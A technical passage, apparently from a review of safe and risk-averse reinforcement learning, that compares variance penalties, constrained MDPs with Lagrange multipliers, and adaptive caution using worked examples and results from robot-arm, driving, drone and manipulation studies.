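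These figures let us estimate the value of $\beta$ at which the arm's behaviour should change. If the arm holds its tip on the target, it earns $1 - 0.105 = 0.895$ per step on average. If it stops at the edge of the region, it earns 0.76 without risk. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the difference of 0.135 per step adds up to 1.35 points of return. The variance of the discounted losses is $0.304/(1-0.81) = 1.6$, so stopping at the edge scores higher under the variance formula once $\beta$ falls below about −1.7. The action rule printed for this experiment omits the factor of one half, which would move the threshold to about −0.84.

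In the sweep, failures fell steadily as $\beta$ went from 0 to −4, and the risk-averse arm learned to hover at the edge of the danger regions. To compare methods across the sweep, Gimelfarb and colleagues divided the return by the number of failures, which estimates how much return the arm collects between failures. This ratio also fixes a trade-off between return and failures, because halving the failures raises it as much as doubling the return does, regardless of how much damage a failure causes.

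In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) compared their method with baseline agents trained using two penalty weights. The agents lost either 1 point or 1,000 points for every step outside a permitted region. In one task, a vehicle had to follow a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side of a lane's centre, although the lane extends only 1.8 metres to either side. In the other, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to fly a loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling. A run counted as safe only if the agent never left the permitted region.

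| Method | Lane: typical error | Lane: safe runs | Loop: typical error | Loop: safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 0.53 m | 1.8% | 1.00 m | 47.3% |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 1.11 m | 100% | 1.14 m | 99.9% |
| Yun and colleagues' method | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m | 100% |

A penalty of 1 had so little effect because, under the reward function, the vehicle could lose more points by staying in the lane than by leaving it. When the path is at its widest, a vehicle at the edge of the lane is 0.7 metres off the path and loses about 7.6 points at each step. The penalty for leaving the lane is only 1 point. Going by sideways error alone, the vehicle scores higher by leaving whenever the path is more than about 25 centimetres outside the lane. The designers could have worked out before training that a penalty of 8 might be enough. The penalty of 1,000, which is over a hundred times the most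 the vehicle can gain by leaving, kept it in the lane but doubled its error.

The same weight can also produce very different agents. On the loop, the ten agents trained with a penalty of 1 differed only in their random starts, yet the 95% interval for a typical agent's share of safe runs ran from 7% to 90%, so a sweep that trains one agent per weight could easily pick the wrong weight.

The method in the last row doesn't use a weight. It adjusts each action so that a backup policy can still return the vehicle to a small region known to be safe, which requires an accurate model of the dynamics. Yun and colleagues trained and tested in the same environments, so the results don't show how any of these agents would perform in a new one.

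### Setting a limit and finding the price

Designers can also set a limit on danger and let an algorithm find the weight that enforces it. The usual model is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a second score to the ordinary one. Let $R(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return and $S(\pi)$ its expected discounted total of a safety signal, for example 1 for every step in a safe state and 0 otherwise. The problem is

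$$\max_\pi\ R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad S(\pi) \ge \tau$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the highest possible safety score is 10, so $\tau = 8$ requires the agent to spend 80% of its discounted time in safe states.

The *Lagrangian* combines the two scores by adding a bonus for exceeding the limit, or a charge for missing it, at a price $\lambda$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(S(\pi) - \tau\big)$$

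The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a caution weight on the penalty $\tau - S(\pi)$. This penalty is zero or negative for a policy that meets the limit, so $L$ is at least as high as the policy's return. For any $\lambda \ge 0$, the maximum of $L$ over all policies is therefore at least as high as the best return that a safe policy can earn. The multiplier $\lambda^*$ minimizes this maximum. If the agent may mix policies at random, the minimum equals the best safe return exactly.

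Suppose policy A has a return of 10 and a safety score of 6, policy B has 7 and 9, and the required score is 8. Their Lagrangians are

$$A:\ 10 - 2\lambda \qquad\qquad B:\ 7 + \lambda$$

Policy A has the higher value when $\lambda$ is below 1, and policy B does when $\lambda$ is above 1. The larger of the two values is therefore lowest at $\lambda^* = 1$, where both equal 8. The best mixture uses A in one third of runs and B in the rest. Its safety score is $6/3 + 18/3 = 8$, and its return is $10/3 + 14/3 = 8$, which matches the value at $\lambda^*$.

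The multiplier also gives the rate at which a stricter limit reduces the return. Raising the required score by half a point, to 8.5, cuts A's share to one sixth and lowers the return by half a point, to 7.5. If the designers double all the rewards, the multiplier doubles to 2 and the mixture stays the same without any change to the limit.

A fixed weight can't reproduce this mixture. At $\lambda = 0.99$, an agent that picks the policy with the highest score always uses A, and at 1.01 it always uses B. At exactly 1 the two policies tie, and depending on how the program breaks ties, the agent may use A every time and fail to meet the limit, or use B every time and lose a point of return. If the agent draws one policy per run, even the correct mixture leaves a third of runs with a safety score of 6.

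### Calculating the multiplier for a new task

An algorithm can find the multiplier by starting at zero and repeating two steps. It picks the policy with the highest Lagrangian at the current price, and then it adjusts the price. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $S(\pi) - \tau$, so a step downhill is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda - \eta\,(S(\pi) - \tau)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The price rises when the chosen policy misses the limit and falls when it exceeds it. With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, $\lambda$ in the example runs through 0, 2, 1.5, 1.17, 0.92, 1.32 and 1.15, and it gradually settles at 1. Near that value each choice of A raises the price twice as much as a choice of B lowers it, so the algorithm ends up choosing B about twice as often. Its record of choices therefore gives the right mixture.

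Feng and colleagues base their transfer method on this procedure, but their printed update uses the policy's return where the safety score belongs. For policy A, that version would calculate 10 − 8 = 2, which would lower the weight. Because the weight can't go below zero, it would stay at zero and the agent would never become cautious. This is probably a misprint, since the Lagrangian requires the safety score and the agents in their experiments did not behave as if the weight were zero.

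The method treats the safety signal, like the reward, as a weighted sum of features. The same successor features then give two action values for each stored policy, $Q_r$ for return and $Q_s$ for safety, and the agent follows

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \left[\,Q_r^{\pi_i}(s,a) + \lambda\,Q_s^{\pi_i}(s,a)\right]$$

The method finds $\lambda$ by calculating the return and safety score of every stored policy on the target task and running the update on those few numbers. It needs the new task's reward and safety weights, but it doesn't need to train a new policy first. It repeats the calculation from the agent's current position, at every step or less often. The safety limit resets each time, so danger the agent has already faced doesn't count against the rest of the run.

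Caution-Aware Transfer attaches one penalty to a whole policy, so its weight can't change how that policy ranks two actions. Here the safety value depends on the state and the action, so the weight can change the ranking. For a fixed $\lambda$, the rule is generalised policy improvement with $\lambda$ times the safety signal added to the reward, so the usual guarantee applies to the weighted score.

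Feng and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the agent's Lagrangian score and the best possible one:

$$\min_i\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big[\phi_{\max}\|w_r - w_r^i\| + \phi_{\max}\|\lambda^* w_s - \lambda_i^* w_s^i\| + |\lambda^* - \tilde\lambda| + \epsilon(1+\tilde\lambda)\Big] + 2\tau\,|\lambda^* - \lambda_i^*|$$

Here $w_r$ and $w_s$ are the target task's reward and safety weights, and $i$ marks the same quantities for a source task. The agent's estimate of the multiplier is $\tilde\lambda$, the error in its action values is at most $\epsilon$, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of a feature vector. The bound is small if some source task resembles the target in its rewards, safety signal and multiplier, and the agent estimates the target's multiplier well. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.1 in that estimate adds 2 points to the bound.

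An agent can have a small gap and still fail to meet the limit. In the example, an agent that always uses policy A at $\lambda = 1$ has a Lagrangian score of 8, the best possible, so its gap is zero, but its safety score is only 6. The rule picks one action in each state without randomising, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether a random policy can have a similar guarantee.

The method also assumes that some mixture of the stored policies meets the limit. If the required score were 9.5, neither A nor B would meet it, so the multiplier would keep rising and the agent would end up choosing almost entirely by safety. A multiplier that never settles is a warning that the library has no acceptable policy for the task.

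### Estimated and fixed multipliers

Feng and colleagues compared estimated multipliers with fixed weights of 0 and 1 in the four rooms, where each step on a trap carried a fixed penalty of 0.1. A weight of 0 ignores the traps, and a weight of 1 adds the penalty to the reward. Estimating the multiplier led to fewer failures than either fixed weight. Estimating it less often led to more failures, but still far fewer than with the fixed weights.

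However, 0 and 1 were poor fixed weights to compare against in this experiment, which limited the discounted trap cost to 0.000005. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a single step on a trap exceeds this limit unless it is more than 193 steps in the future, and runs last only 200 steps, so the limit effectively means "no traps". A weight of 1 lets the agent step on a trap for any object worth more than 0.1. Preventing this for an object worth 1 would require a weight of about 10, so a fixed weight of 10 or 20 might have done much better.

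The estimate also needs some tuning. Feng and colleagues set the first step size to 1,000, so if the best-looking policy is about to step on a trap, the multiplier jumps from 0 to about 100 in one update.

Other results support the method more strongly. Tighter limits led to fewer failures, as they should. Most of the remaining failures seem to have come from random exploration, since they almost stopped once the experimenters turned it off halfway through the sequence of tasks. An agent that estimated the multiplier but didn't choose among several stored policies failed about as often and collected less reward. The safety therefore seems to come from the multiplier, and much of the return from the stored policies.

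A limit doesn't guarantee a safer agent than a fixed penalty. Yun and colleagues trained two constraint-based agents with a limit of zero violations. The one with a Lagrange multiplier was safe in 30.0% of runs in the lane and 58.6% on the loop. The other used Constrained Policy Optimization, which is designed to stay near the limit at every update, and was safe in 64.2% and 70.0%. The agent trained with a fixed penalty of 1,000 was safe far more often in both tasks. With a limit of zero, the update can only raise the Lagrange multiplier or leave it unchanged, so that agent's result may depend heavily on how fast the multiplier rises during training.

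### One policy for many limits

Operators may want to change the limit after training, for instance when a car leaves an empty motorway for crowded streets. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains one policy that takes the limit as an input. The limit is a maximum cost per run, and the simulated robots incur cost for speeding or leaving a permitted area.

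The agent gathers data under only three limits, 20, 40 and 60. It learns action values of the form $\psi(s,a)\cdot z(\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is now the limit. Successor features have the same structure, with reward weights in place of the limit. This structure lets the agent estimate values for limits it has never trained under. For each limit, the agent then solves a small convex problem to get a multiplier, works out which actions are best under that multiplier, and trains the policy to choose them.

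Yao and colleagues tested the policy on five tasks at 13 cost limits from 10 to 70. Depending on the task, it exceeded the limit by an average of 0.2 to 3.1 units. A standard Lagrangian method given the limit as an extra input exceeded it by an average of 5.3 to 13.2 units.

They also tried blending the outputs of two policies trained for the nearest limits. In one drone task, this exceeded the limit by 48 units on average, compared with 0.2 for their own method. In the one-third mixture of A and B, the agent follows one policy for a whole run, so the average cost lies between the two. Blending outputs doesn't guarantee this. If one policy steers a drone left of a pillar and the other steers it right, the average of the two would steer it into the pillar. Blending worked well for a four-legged robot, where it was safer than their method and earned about 5% less reward.

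### Adjusting caution during a run

A single weight on caution for a whole run can be too high in open space and too low among obstacles. *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2023) describes a drone that adjusts its caution at every step. The drone weighs 27.5 grams and detects obstacles with four laser beams, so it misses anything between them. It learns a distribution of returns for each action and scores the action by CVaR, the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of those returns. A lower $\alpha$ means more caution.

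At each step the drone measures $V$, the spread of the lower half of the predicted returns. If $V$ has risen since the previous step, $\alpha$ goes down, and if $V$ has fallen, $\alpha$ goes up. Adding up the changes gives, with the settings in the paper,

$$\alpha_t = 0.1 + \frac{0.9}{1+e^{-x_t}}, \qquad x_t = x_0 - (V_t - V_0)$$

With $x_0 = 3$, $\alpha$ starts at about 0.96, then falls to 0.55 when $V$ has risen by 3 and to 0.14 when it has risen by 6. The drone's caution therefore depends on the current spread relative to the starting value $V_0$. If $V_0$ is the first measurement of the flight, a drone that takes off among obstacles will have that level of danger as its baseline.

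The table gives results from 100 simulated environments with 12 obstacles each. Flights that neither reached the goal nor collided ran out of time.

| How the drone scores actions | Reached the goal | Collided | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% of returns | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| Worst 25% | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| Worst 50% | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| Average of all returns | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
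| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

With only two obstacles, the adaptive drone had no clear advantage. In 15 real flights per setting, the risk-neutral drone crashed five times, while the adaptive drone and the one based on the worst 10% of outcomes never crashed. Of those two, the adaptive drone's flights were about 15% to 20% shorter. All the drones got stuck in a U-shaped obstacle.

Liu and colleagues still set by hand how strongly $\alpha$ responds to $V$, and they suggest optimising this in future work. This setting is even more sensitive to the scale of the rewards than a weight on variance, because doubling the rewards quadruples $V$, so the response would have to be four times weaker. $V$ also reflects chance and what the lasers can't detect, and it may stay small when the drone's dynamics change in a way the drone has never experienced. Han and Feng's agent instead adjusts to its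 inexperience, starting out cautious and becoming less so as it learns which environment it is in.

### Choosing the limit

Someone still has to choose the limit in a constraint, but this is usually easier than choosing a weight because people can picture what a limit means. An operator or a regulator can argue about whether a robot should spend 80% or 95% of its time in safe areas without knowing how the engineers scaled the rewards. A limit of 0.000005 on discounted cost is no easier to picture than a weight, so designers who use such a figure should also explain what it means for a run.

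A limit is also more reliable when the reward changes, which matters for transfer. Suppose the target task raises policy A's return from 10 to 16 and leaves everything else the same. With a fixed weight of 1, the robot now chooses A by 22 to 16 and misses the required safety score. With a limit, it recalculates the multiplier as 3, and the best mixture still uses A in a third of runs.

This isn't always what the operators want. If A's return has gone up because the deliveries are urgent, they might accept more wear on the floor, and a fixed weight on caution makes that trade automatically. A limit also gives no credit for extra safety. If two policies both meet the limit, one with a return of 8 and a safety score of 8 beats one with a return of 7.9 and a perfect safety score of 10. A fixed weight seems right for wear on the floor, and a limit is better for injuries, perhaps with a small weight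 added to reward safety beyond the limit.

The other objection is that nobody can tune a weight by trial and error where failures are harmful. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and a sweep over five weights would need that many for each. This is practical in a simulator. The four-room sweep covered 384 million steps for the agent with successor features alone, and its many simulated failures harmed nobody.

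Calculating the multiplier from stored successor features avoids most of these trials, but only if the old experience still applies. If a wet floor lowers the true safety scores of A and B from 6 and 9 to 4 and 7, the algorithm still calculates a multiplier of 1 and predicts that its mixture will score 8, but the true score is 6.

If even one failure is unacceptable, designers can set a prohibitive weight instead of tuning it, as with CARL's penalty of 10,000 for each network that predicts a catastrophe. Deciding when the penalty should apply is then the difficult part, and CARL's results were sensitive to that choice. If the robot has to learn the right weight in the real environment, it should start with a high one and lower it as it gathers evidence. Starting too high sacrifices some return in the early runs, but this is better than the accidents caused by starting too low.

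## How penalised agents behave in new environments

A cautious agent usually gives up return in visible ways, such as slowing down, keeping away from edges or taking a longer route. Comparing two separately trained agents is a poor way to study this behaviour because they may also differ in what they have learned. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their work on CARL, which trains in sandboxes and penalises predicted catastrophes. They ran one trained model twice in the same new environment, subtracted the penalty in only one run, and compared the runs frame by frame from the same timestep.

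### The same model with and without the penalty

The car in this comparison was 0.15 wide, 50% wider than the widest car in training. It clipped the corner without the penalty, but with the penalty it drove more slowly, took a wider turn and got around the corner. Sometimes it swung so wide that it had to back up before finishing.

The car loses points at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal, so it loses slightly more on a slow, wide turn than on a tight one. But reaching the goal earns a bonus of 100, and touching the road edge ends the run. The careful car loses those few extra points and still collects the bonus. Touching the edge did not end runs in the sandboxes, so a planner that uses only predicted reward may not account for losing the bonus.

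In the pole-balancing task, the pole was 1.0 long, compared with at most 0.8 in training. The penalised agent accepted higher action costs to keep the pole upright, and it used much more of the rail. This reduced the risk of dropping the pole but increased the risk of running off the end, which also counts as a catastrophe. In the half-cheetah task, the front foot was disabled and sometimes ended up too far back. The penalised agent recovered by angling the other joints of the front leg differently.

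These descriptions cover selected runs, so they don't show how often the car backed up or the cheetah recovered. The learning curves show that with the longest pole, the two cautious versions of CARL earned more reward than the other methods from the first episode by delaying the fall. The cheetah with the catastrophe penalty began at about the same level as the one without it and pulled ahead only halfway through its ten practice episodes.

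### Three tests with a robot arm

Experiments with a simulated two-jointed arm show the drawbacks of caution in more detail. Three groups, each using a different kind of danger, trained the arm to reach four targets and then tested it on others.

| | Gimelfarb and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | El Hajj Chehade and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of caution | Variance penalty | Limit on safety cost | Occupancy penalty, c = 5 |
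| Test targets | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Danger regions | Circles around 6 of the 12 targets | Circles around 6 of the 12 targets | One rectangle, added for the test |
| Harm inside | 3.5% chance per step of losing 3 points | 0.1 points per step | Entering counts as a failure |
| Repeats | 10 training runs | 10 training runs | 100 test runs |
| Failures | Considerably fewer than risk-neutral transfer | Generally the fewest of the transfer methods | Substantially fewer than risk-neutral transfer |
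| Return or distance | Return far above agents without successor features | Return rose as the arm learned more tasks | Slightly further from the target on average |

In the experiment by Gimelfarb and colleagues, the risk-averse arm stopped at the edge of a danger circle, while the risk-neutral arm went to the target in the middle. Ignoring travel time, an arm that holds its tip on such a target for a 500-step run has 17.5 failures on average and earns about 448 points after penalties. An arm that waits at the edge has no failures and earns 380 points. Its return is about 15% lower, a loss of nearly 4 points for each failure avoided, even after counting the 3-point penalty for each failure.

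An agent can also have a low failure count because it isn't doing the task. At most caution settings, the arm with successor features failed slightly more often than a risk-averse arm without them, apparently because it found the test targets and hovered right beside the danger, where random noise in its movements could push it in. The other arm could not reliably find some of the targets.

Feng and colleagues made the harm certain instead of random. An agent receives 0.9 points per step at the centre of a danger circle after subtracting the cost, compared with 0.76 at the edge, so an agent that includes the cost in its reward enters the circle. Staying inside indefinitely gives a discounted cost of 1.0 at $\gamma = 0.9$, ten times the limit of 0.1, so the constrained agent has to keep out. The variance-penalised agent did not avoid these regions. When Feng and colleagues restored the random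 losses, the two methods were about equally safe.

El Hajj Chehade and colleagues instead trained their four stored policies without any danger region. The dangerous rectangle first appeared in the test, where the arm had to avoid it using only behaviour it had already learned. They compared their method only with risk-neutral transfer.

The three methods cannot be ranked fairly by their failure counts because each study counts failures differently. If the same arm spent 500 steps in a danger region, Gimelfarb and colleagues would expect 17 or 18 failures, Feng and colleagues would count 500, and El Hajj Chehade and colleagues would record one failed run. The repeats are not comparable either, because ten training runs show how much the result depends on random starts in training, whereas 100 test runs of the same stored policies show how often those policies fail. Only Feng and colleagues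 directly compare two of these methods, and their result depends on whether the harm is random.

### Safer driving that is also faster

In more recent work on driving, caution did not slow the car down. Huang, Li and colleagues trained a simulated car to change lanes on a motorway (*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, 2026). A teacher policy first learned in a simpler environment, where it earned reward just for moving. In the target environment, a student policy drove until its safety cost exceeded a threshold, and then the teacher took over for the rest of the run.

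The safety cost is zero when the car is at least 1.2 seconds of travel away from the vehicles around it, and rises as the gap shrinks. At 20 metres per second, the required gap is 24 metres, and a gap of 12 metres gives a cost of 0.5. The teacher can therefore intervene before a crash. A Lagrange multiplier on the same cost also controls how strongly the student's learning favours actions the teacher would choose.

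Huang and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 steps in the target environment, then tested it in simulated traffic and in a replay of vehicle movements recorded on a US highway. The table gives the share of runs with a crash and the average speed in metres per second. PPO and SAC are standard learning algorithms.

| Method | Simulated traffic, medium density: crashes | Speed | Replayed traffic: crashes | Speed |
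|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1% | 21.8 | 9% | 21.9 |
| Another method with expert takeovers | 3% | 20.7 | 11% | 20.0 |
| Fine-tuning the teacher | 3% | 20.5 | 10% | 19.2 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 5% | 20.3 | 15% | 19.5 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 8% | 20.8 | 39% | 20.8 |

The car trained in the target traffic was both the safest and the fastest. Agents often drive slowly because they don't know which manoeuvres are safe at speed. This car had a lot of practice in which to learn that, whereas CARL's car had only ten episodes to get used to its width.

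The crash rate rose from 1% to 9% on replayed traffic, and the lead over simple fine-tuning shrank to one percentage point. Part of the increase may come from the replay itself, because recorded vehicles follow their original paths and cannot brake or make room for the agent's car, as real drivers might.

### Quick grasps and careful grasps

In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied a robot with a wheeled base and an arm. An operator can change how cautious the robot is while it is running. A teacher policy first learns with information that only the simulator has, such as exact obstacle heights. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher using a depth camera.

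The caution setting $\beta$ changes how much weight the teacher's training gives to bad outcomes. If $\tau$ is a fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, their total weight is

$$g(\tau) = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \beta\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $\beta = 0$, the worst fifth of outcomes has a weight of 20%, as in an ordinary average. At $\beta = 1$ it has 56%, and at $\beta = -1$ only 3%. (Positive values mean more caution here, unlike in the entropic utility used by Gimelfarb and colleagues.)

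The tests covered navigating around obstacles, one of which moved, and lifting a cube from a table. Each evaluation used 800 simulated runs, normally 25 in each of 32 environments. Overall, the adjustable policies performed about as well as the risk-neutral ones. To make differences in caution easier to see, the experimenters also ran 800 trials with the cube near the limit of the robot's reach. Risk-averse settings gave a higher average return over the worst 20% of runs, and risk-seeking settings gave a higher average over all runs.

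The robot's behaviour explains both results. Risk-seeking policies grasped the cube sooner, which left more time to collect the reward for holding it at its goal, but some of their grasps were poor. The better setting depends on what happens after the robot drops a cube. If it can just pick up another one, the quicker policy is probably the right choice.

More caution stopped helping at the most extreme settings. At $\beta = 1$, the most cautious setting used in training, the risk-averse behaviour became weaker. A version that used CVaR performed much worse when CVaR covered less than the worst 5% of outcomes. The network describes the return with 200 equally likely values, so 5% corresponds to ten of them and 1% to two, and Groom and colleagues suspect that estimates from so few values are too noisy. All of these tests were in simulation. The method also treats the predicted distribution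 of returns as correct, so the robot is no more cautious in a building where that prediction is wrong.

### The price of caution

In familiar conditions, the penalty can help only if the old behaviour was too risky. This explains why CARL's catastrophe penalty slightly reduced reward on familiar poles and cars, where ordinary planning already had few accidents. Caution can also reduce reward in new conditions, as CARL's worst-half rule did with the half-cheetah.

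A strict limit can give up more reward than a mild penalty because no reward is large enough to justify exceeding it. Feng and colleagues also tested a simulated robot that could press two buttons on its way to a goal, one of them inside a trap. Over four tasks, the button in the trap was worth 4, 1, 5 and 3 points, and entering the trap incurred a cost of 1. A robot that subtracts the cost from its reward would gain 4 points from the button in the third task. The limit on discounted cost was 0.001, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ a cost of 1 stays below the limit only if it is more than 687 steps away. Runs lasted 500 steps, so the limit in effect forbade the button in every task, which is appropriate if the trap injures someone but wasteful if it only scratches the robot's paint.

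Stopping short of the goal matters more in some tasks than in others. The robot arm lost only 15% of its reward by waiting 0.06 from the target, because its reward declined gradually with distance. If the arm had to pick up an object at the target, stopping short would earn nothing. Average distance to the target would not show this difference, so operators should check how many runs complete the task.

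Failure rates can hide a similar difference. In El Hajj Chehade and colleagues' gridworld example, transfer from cautiously trained policies failed far more often than risk-neutral transfer, but the two agents failed in different ways. The cautious agent set off in the opposite direction and mostly failed to find a path to the goal. The risk-neutral agent took a route alongside a danger block, and random slips sometimes pushed it in. If a missed delivery matters little but a collision is serious, the cautious agent might be the better one despite its 80% failure rate.

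An agent may also stop moving. Suppose every action sequence that takes CARL's car round the corner includes a step where one network predicts a catastrophe. Each such sequence loses 10,000 points, while staying on the straight loses only a few points per step, so the car waits. This is probably why the more sensitive catastrophe threshold described earlier left the car unable to turn the corner in many runs. Very high caution had similar effects in *TRAM*, where the robot seldom reached its goal, and in the work of Santos and colleagues, where the explorer stayed in a corner.

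Whether waiting is safe depends on the environment. A stationary robot in a warehouse corridor may be harmless, but a car that stops on a motorway is a hazard. Experiments that define danger as a fixed region usually give the agent somewhere harmless to stand, so they make waiting look safer than it may be elsewhere.

### Data the agent never collects

A cautious agent can keep wrongly avoiding a region because it never collects the data that would lower the penalty. Suppose a delivery robot gets a return of 8 by crossing some green tiles and 7 by going round them. It predicts both returns correctly, but its networks disagree about the tiles, and the resulting penalty of 2 lowers the score for crossing to 6, so the robot goes round. If each crossing halved the disagreement, the penalty would fall to 0.5 after two crossings, and the score would rise to 7.5. The robot never makes those two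 crossings, so it loses a point of return on every delivery for as long as it works there.

This happens only if the penalty applies to uncertainty itself. With CARL's penalty, the robot would cross the tiles on its first trip if no network predicted a catastrophe there, and the networks would learn from the crossing. More experience would not remove a variance penalty if the outcome really is random. The variance-penalised agent in the four rooms avoided lucky objects because their outcomes were random, not because it lacked data.

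Caution can also increase the amount of data an agent collects. In CARL's target environments, a catastrophe ended the run, so a car that crashed at the first corner learned nothing about the road beyond it. With the widest car, the agent with the catastrophe penalty had fewer collisions as it practised. Of the other agents, only an adversarially trained one noticeably improved its reward. Careful behaviour was therefore a good way to learn in this task, because a slow, wide line avoided the danger and still passed through the new part of the road.

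Exploration also makes agents less safe. In the four rooms, the agents of Feng and colleagues took a random action on 12% of steps, or about 24 times in a full 200-step run, and those actions seem to have caused most of the remaining failures. Turning exploration off is sensible if the agent has already learned enough. But in a building with new dynamics, it would also remove many of the agent's chances to learn that a route it avoids is safe.

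Teacher takeovers reduce this problem but do not remove it. In Huang and colleagues' method, the student still learns from the teacher's driving during a takeover, though with less weight on actions that the student itself would be unlikely to choose. It does not learn what its own next action would have led to. When Huang and colleagues replaced the adjustable takeover threshold with a fixed one, the car's average speed in light traffic fell from 22.0 to 19.4 metres per second, and crashes rose from 1% to 7% of runs. This fits the idea that constant supervision prevents a student from learning to drive, but a fixed threshold could also do harm by letting the teacher intervene too late.

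To measure the exploration lost to a penalty, an experiment would need to keep the model and task fixed, vary only the penalty, and record which safe regions the agent still avoids after long practice. CARL's rollout comparison comes close to varying only the penalty, but it covers single runs rather than what the agent goes on to learn.

### Caution that fades and caution that stays

Zhang and colleagues compare CARL to a person in a rental car, who drives slowly at first and relaxes within minutes. The agent should likewise become less cautious as new data narrows its predictions. Their evidence for this in the target environment is indirect. The falling collision rate shows that the car was learning, but not that it had begun to drive faster or take tighter turns. The half-cheetah that planned for the worst half of returns started far below the others and then improved substantially. This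 may reflect fading pessimism, but ordinary learning could have had the same effect.

A penalty on a marked danger zone stays the same however much the agent learns. Operators want this for a stairwell, which is as dangerous on the thousandth trip as on the first, but someone has to remove the mark from a wet patch once it dries. A penalty for diverging from old behaviour can also outlast its reason. In the earlier grid experiment, an agent kept avoiding a region after the designers had removed the negative reward there. A variance penalty changes with experience because the estimate of the variance becomes more accurate, which may make the agent less cautious or more so.

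It is risky to reduce an agent's caution because nothing has gone wrong recently. If a hazard causes an accident in one run out of 1,000, an agent has a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without seeing it. Huang and colleagues relax the teacher's control according to the student's recent safety performance, so their method has this weakness in principle. Their safety signal helps because it records when the car follows too closely, which happens far more often than a crash, so a bad student should be detected early. But a hazard that gives no warning, such as an unmarked hole, would not show up in that record.

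Their theory offers little protection once the teacher steps back. It says that the return of the combined teacher and student differs from the teacher's by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\omega)\,R_{\max}\sqrt{-\log\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\omega$ is the share of the two policies' disagreement that occurs where the teacher is in control, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\delta$ is the smallest probability that the student gives to any action. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\delta = 0.01$ and Huang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, the bound is about $30{,}000(1-\omega)$. Returns cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative unless $\omega$ is above about 99.7%. Huang and colleagues present it as a description of how intervention affects the return and do not claim that it guarantees safety.

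*SafeAdapt* lets the agent keep learning but restricts its updates to a set of policies that has a safety certificate. It has no weight to tune, and high rewards cannot move the policy outside the set. The restriction does not tighten when the agent lacks experience or loosen when its experience is good.

Suppose a robot is certified to take corners at up to 0.5 metres per second, but 0.8 would be safe and more profitable in the new building. With a penalty on model uncertainty, the robot might eventually reach 0.8, because the penalty might shrink as it speeds up a little at a time. A robot restricted to the certified set stops at 0.5 unless someone certifies a larger set. But if the new floor is slippery and the true limit is 0.3, the certificate from the dry floor still allows 0.5, so a robot that stays within it can corner too fast to be safe.
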